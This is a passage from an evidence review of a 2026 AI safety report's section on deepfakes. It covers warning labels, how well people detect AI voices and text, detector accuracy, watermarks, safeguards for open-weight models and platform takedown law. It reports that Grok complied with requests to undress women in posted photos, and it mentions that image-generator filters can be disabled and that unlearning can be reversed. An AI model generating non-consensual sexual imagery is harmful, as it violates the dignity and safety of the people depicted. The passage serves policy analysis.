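The 10.7% figure isn't in the journal version. It is presumably the share of unwarned viewers who picked the deepfake as the odd clip. If so, the two groups answered different questions, so the comparison mixes the effect of the warning with the effect of being told what to look for.

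The 21.6% figure also understates how well people judge a single clip, because it counts only those who judged five in a row correctly. Someone who judged each clip correctly 74% of the time would get all five right in about 22% of attempts. A newer test by Which? (2026), a British consumer organisation, also counted only perfect scores. When shown two fake and two real videos, 70% of people got at least one wrong, which is also consistent with an accuracy of about 74% per video. Which?'s *Ultra-realistic deepfakes herald the next generation of scams* gives the sample as 514 adults.

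A bigger problem is that Lewis and colleagues didn't test the kind of label a platform would use. The 2026 report describes "warning labels on AI-generated videos", but the warning applied to the whole set of clips. A platform's label would identify the fake video, so viewers wouldn't have to detect it themselves. The label's effectiveness would then depend on whether viewers disregard a video they know is fake.

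Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested whether warnings stop deepfakes from influencing viewers, in three experiments with 673 participants in total. The deepfakes showed a fictional official admitting to a bribe, or a fictional vegan influencer admitting that she had eaten meat. Among participants who were warned and said they believed the video was fake, 45% to 54% still judged the person guilty because of what it showed. When background noise hid the official's confession, only 10% to 12% judged him guilty because of the video.

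These participants had little other information, and Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that some may have treated the video as part of the story they had been told. Their result is still better evidence about labels than the one in the report, and it's less encouraging. Mistaken labels also do damage. In one experiment, a warning that falsely called a genuine confession a deepfake cut the share of people who believed the confession from 90% to 66%.

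### Can people still tell?

The 2026 report says AI-generated content has become harder to tell apart from real content since January 2025, and its summary gives two figures to support this.

The report states that participants mistook AI-generated text for human writing 77% of the time. The figure comes from *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2025), in which Jones, Rathi and colleagues had people chat for five minutes with either a human or an AI and then say which it was. It is the result for OpenAI's GPT-4o in a repeat of the study with undergraduates. The number is correct, but it measures how students judged a conversation partner, not a piece of writing, and they judged real humans to be human only 71% of the time. In the main experiment, the older GPT-4 was judged human 54% of the time and real humans 67%. The finding is most relevant to romance fraud,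 where a criminal needs to keep up a conversation but doesn't need to imitate a particular person.

The other figure is that listeners mistook AI voices "for real speakers" 80% of the time. This wording is misleading because the 80% measures whether a clone sounds like a given person, not whether it sounds human. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) reports two studies with clones of 220 speakers. In the first, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and said whether the same person was speaking in both, without being told that some of the voices might be artificial. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, they said yes about 80% of the time.

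A separate group of 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 67.4% of the real voices and 60.8% of the clones, so about 39% of clones passed as real when listeners knew what to look for. The main text of the 2026 report describes the 80% figure more accurately than the summary does.

The 80% figure may be more relevant to scams, because a parent who answers the phone wonders who is calling, not whether the caller is a machine. But the listeners were comparing strangers' voices, mostly in clips of a few seconds. A parent knows their child's voice far better, though they may listen less carefully in a panic.

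Neither study shows a change since January 2025, because neither repeated the same test over time, and GPT-4o dates from May 2024. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* later confirmed that voices are a problem, finding that listeners tended to label clones as human. Training may not help much. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* found that brief training changed listeners' brain responses to fake speech but didn't make them better at identifying it.

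### Detection software

Detection software looks for statistical traces that AI leaves in an image, video or recording. The 2026 report says that detection benchmarks "perform about 50% worse" on real-world deepfakes. This refers to the detectors' scores, since benchmarks are collections of test examples.

In *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), Chandra, Lee and colleagues collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as possibly fake in 2024. They measured open-source detectors mainly by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine item. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and a coin toss has 0.5. Compared with the older tests, average AUC fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. (The scores printed for the three main video detectors imply a fall of about 41%.)

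Detectors that did "about 50% worse" lost almost all of their ability, because their scores fell from nearly 1 to about 0.5, which is roughly what guessing would achieve. One audio detector went from a perfect score to 0.43, which is worse than guessing.

Commercial detectors did much better, which the 2026 report doesn't mention. The best ones classified 78% of videos, 89% of audio and 82% of images correctly. Chandra and colleagues estimate that trained human analysts would reach at least 90%. Their collection is probably harder than everyday material, because users often submitted items they couldn't judge themselves. The audio figure may be too high, though, because the researchers relied partly on commercial detectors to decide which recordings were fake.

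Even 89% accuracy would be too low for screening phone calls. The best audio detector's published scores imply that it catches 84% of fakes and wrongly flags roughly 7% of genuine recordings. If a bank received 100,000 calls, of which 100 used a cloned voice, the detector would catch 84 of those and raise about 7,000 false alarms. Barrington and colleagues point out that most detectors also work on finished recordings. The victim of a phone scam needs a warning during the call.

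*Is this real?* (Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that software was better than people at telling real from fake in still images of faces, but worse in videos. The fake stills came from an older generator, StyleGAN2, so the software's advantage may not hold for newer images.

### Watermarks, origin records and logs

A watermark is a signal that the AI system adds to the content itself, such as a faint pattern in the pixels or a slight preference for certain words. People don't notice it, but software designed to detect it can. An origin record is information attached to the file, often with a digital signature, that says where the content came from. Cameras can also add these records to genuine photographs to prove that they are real. Logs are records an AI company keeps of what its system has produced, which it can compare with a suspicious item.

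All of these can help confirm that an image came from a particular system, but the absence of a watermark or log entry proves little. The image could be genuine, it could come from a system that doesn't use these methods, or someone could have removed the signal.

Bengio and colleagues give different estimates of how much skill it takes to remove these signals. The summary of the 2025 section says "moderately skilled actors" can usually do it, while the main text mentions "sophisticated adversaries". The November 2025 Key Update says relatively simple processing can remove, forge or degrade the signals. Three months later, the 2026 report returned to "skilled actors". For most of the harms in the section, the lower estimates of skill matter more, because a criminal needs only one tool that works.

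The 2026 report is more positive about combining measures. It says new research shows that several measures, used within a broader system of standards and policies, can make up for one another's weaknesses. Its only source for this is a paper on Google DeepMind's watermarking system, SynthID-Image, which the bibliography marks with an asterisk as work from an AI company. A developer's paper about its own system can show that watermarking is practical on a large scale, but it's weak evidence that combining measures would protect people from criminals who choose other tools.

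Bengio cites a study that found AI companies kept their earlier voluntary commitments inconsistently, and did best on measures such as watermarking. Watermarking helps against deception, but it does much less for a pupil whose classmates already know that the nude picture is fake.

### Stopping people from making the content

A company that runs an image generator on its own servers can limit access to vetted users, refuse certain requests and check each image before delivering it. None of these safeguards is secure with an open-weight model, because users run their own copy and can switch off its filters.

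*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares two image generators from 2022. OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in April and kept it on its own servers. The company filtered sexual content out of the training data, blocked explicit requests and the names of celebrities, checked the outputs and suspended suspicious users. Researchers later found ways to make it produce some sexual content, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it to make NCII of particular people at scale. In August, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion as an open-weight model. It had a licence and a content filter, but users could easily disable the filter, and the training data included a substantial amount of sexual material. Modified versions became effective tools for making NCII.

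The comparison is persuasive evidence that safeguards as a whole make a difference, but it can't show which one mattered most because the two systems differed in almost all of them.

The 2026 report cites the same paper when it says that removing sexual content from training data is emerging as an effective method. The idea is that a model that has seen no sexual images will struggle to produce them, even on a user's own computer. But the paper's evidence on safeguards comes from a review of earlier work. Its new data show which open-weight video models people use for sexual content in general, and the researchers assume that the pattern is similar for non-consensual content.

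The differences between models are large. Mochi 1 accounted for 13.6% of the search results for non-sexual models on the sharing site Civitai and an archive of it, but only 0.7% of those for sexual models. Wan 2.x accounted for 41% of the non-sexual results and 62% of the sexual ones. But it also accounted for 91% of the non-sexual videos on Civitai and 94% of the sexual ones, so much of its dominance there is probably due to its overall popularity.

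The Key Update was more cautious about filtering. Bengio reported that filtering may protect open-weight models more robustly than other methods do, but may work better against complex abilities, such as helping to develop weapons, than against simple ones, such as producing offensive text. It's unclear whether generating nude images counts as a complex or a simple ability. Developers also struggle to find every harmful item in a huge dataset. The main alternative, training a finished model to "unlearn" something, looks even weaker, because further training on fewer than 100 examples can reverse it.

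The Key Update also explained that companies use safeguards in layers so that if one fails, another may still stop the harm. Open-weight models undermine this approach because a user can remove several layers at once. This matters especially for AI-generated CSAM, which Bengio said is most commonly made with modified open-weight image generators. At least 12 companies had published safety frameworks for their most advanced models, but these mainly covered weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous AI, so a company could follow its framework fully without doing anything about fake nudes.

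Kamachee and colleagues suggest also intervening at the few websites through which most modified models spread. The 2026 section doesn't discuss this option, although it cites the study by Hawkins and colleagues that found tens of thousands of celebrity models on Civitai.

### Grok and the safeguards of a closed service

People can misuse chatbots that companies run themselves, as well as open-weight models. From late December 2025, users of the social network X asked its built-in chatbot, Grok, developed by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women in photographs that other people had posted. Grok often complied and published the result in reply. The evidence in the 2026 report ends too early to cover this.

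The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Its definition of sexualised included people in swimwear or underwear, and the group didn't establish how many images showed real people who had not consented. The estimate therefore doesn't measure the number of victims, but it does show that the filters were blocking little.

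In January, X restricted image generation on the network to paying subscribers and then announced that it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing. Reuters reporters then tested Grok with clothed photographs of themselves and their colleagues. In their first round, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests. The UK regulator Ofcom and the European Commission opened investigations into X that month.

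DALL-E 2 and Grok were both services that their developers controlled, so open weights can't explain the difference between them. Controlling a service lets a company prevent abuse, but the company still has to apply safeguards. The 2026 report mentions that users can sometimes bypass safeguards, which is a different problem from a provider barely applying them.

### When everyone knows the image is fake

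The report's strongest point about countermeasures is that recognising a fake doesn't always prevent the harm. In 2025, Bengio argued that damage to a person's reputation and relationships may persist after an image is proven fake, because people often keep their first emotional response. The experiments by Clark and Lewandowsky support this, although they didn't test sexual images. The 2026 report gives CSAM as its example, where the point is stronger because the harm doesn't depend on whether viewers believe the image is real. Even if a detector identified every fake, a sexual image of a child would still be unacceptable, and a woman would still lack control over who sees a fake nude of her.

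For these harms, preventing the image or removing it quickly matters more. Yet the 2026 section's discussion of countermeasures doesn't mention takedown, image matching or support for victims. It refers readers to the report's sections on technical safeguards and open-weight models, but not to section 3.5, on societal resilience, where such measures would fit best.

Image matching turns a picture into a short code, or hash, which platforms compare with the codes of new uploads. With services such as StopNCII, victims can create the code on their own device, so they don't have to send the picture to anyone. The method can stop copies of a known image on the platforms that take part, but not new fakes of the same person.

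Whether platforms take down intimate images depends heavily on the law behind the complaint. In a 2024 experiment, Li Qiwei and colleagues posted 50 AI-generated nude images of invented people on X, then reported half as copyright violations and half as non-consensual nudity. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright within about a day, but none of the other 25 within three weeks. US copyright law gave platforms a strong reason to act on complaints, and no federal law then did the same for intimate images. The sample was small and covered only one platform.

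The Take It Down Act, which became US law in May 2025, is meant to change that. It makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of a person without consent, including realistic AI fakes. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The experiment on X suggests that such a legal duty could make a large difference, though it tested copyright law rather than the new act. Even if platforms comply fully, the victim first has to find the image and report it. In a school, classmates may save copies to their phones before the 48 hours are up, and a takedown request doesn't remove those copies.
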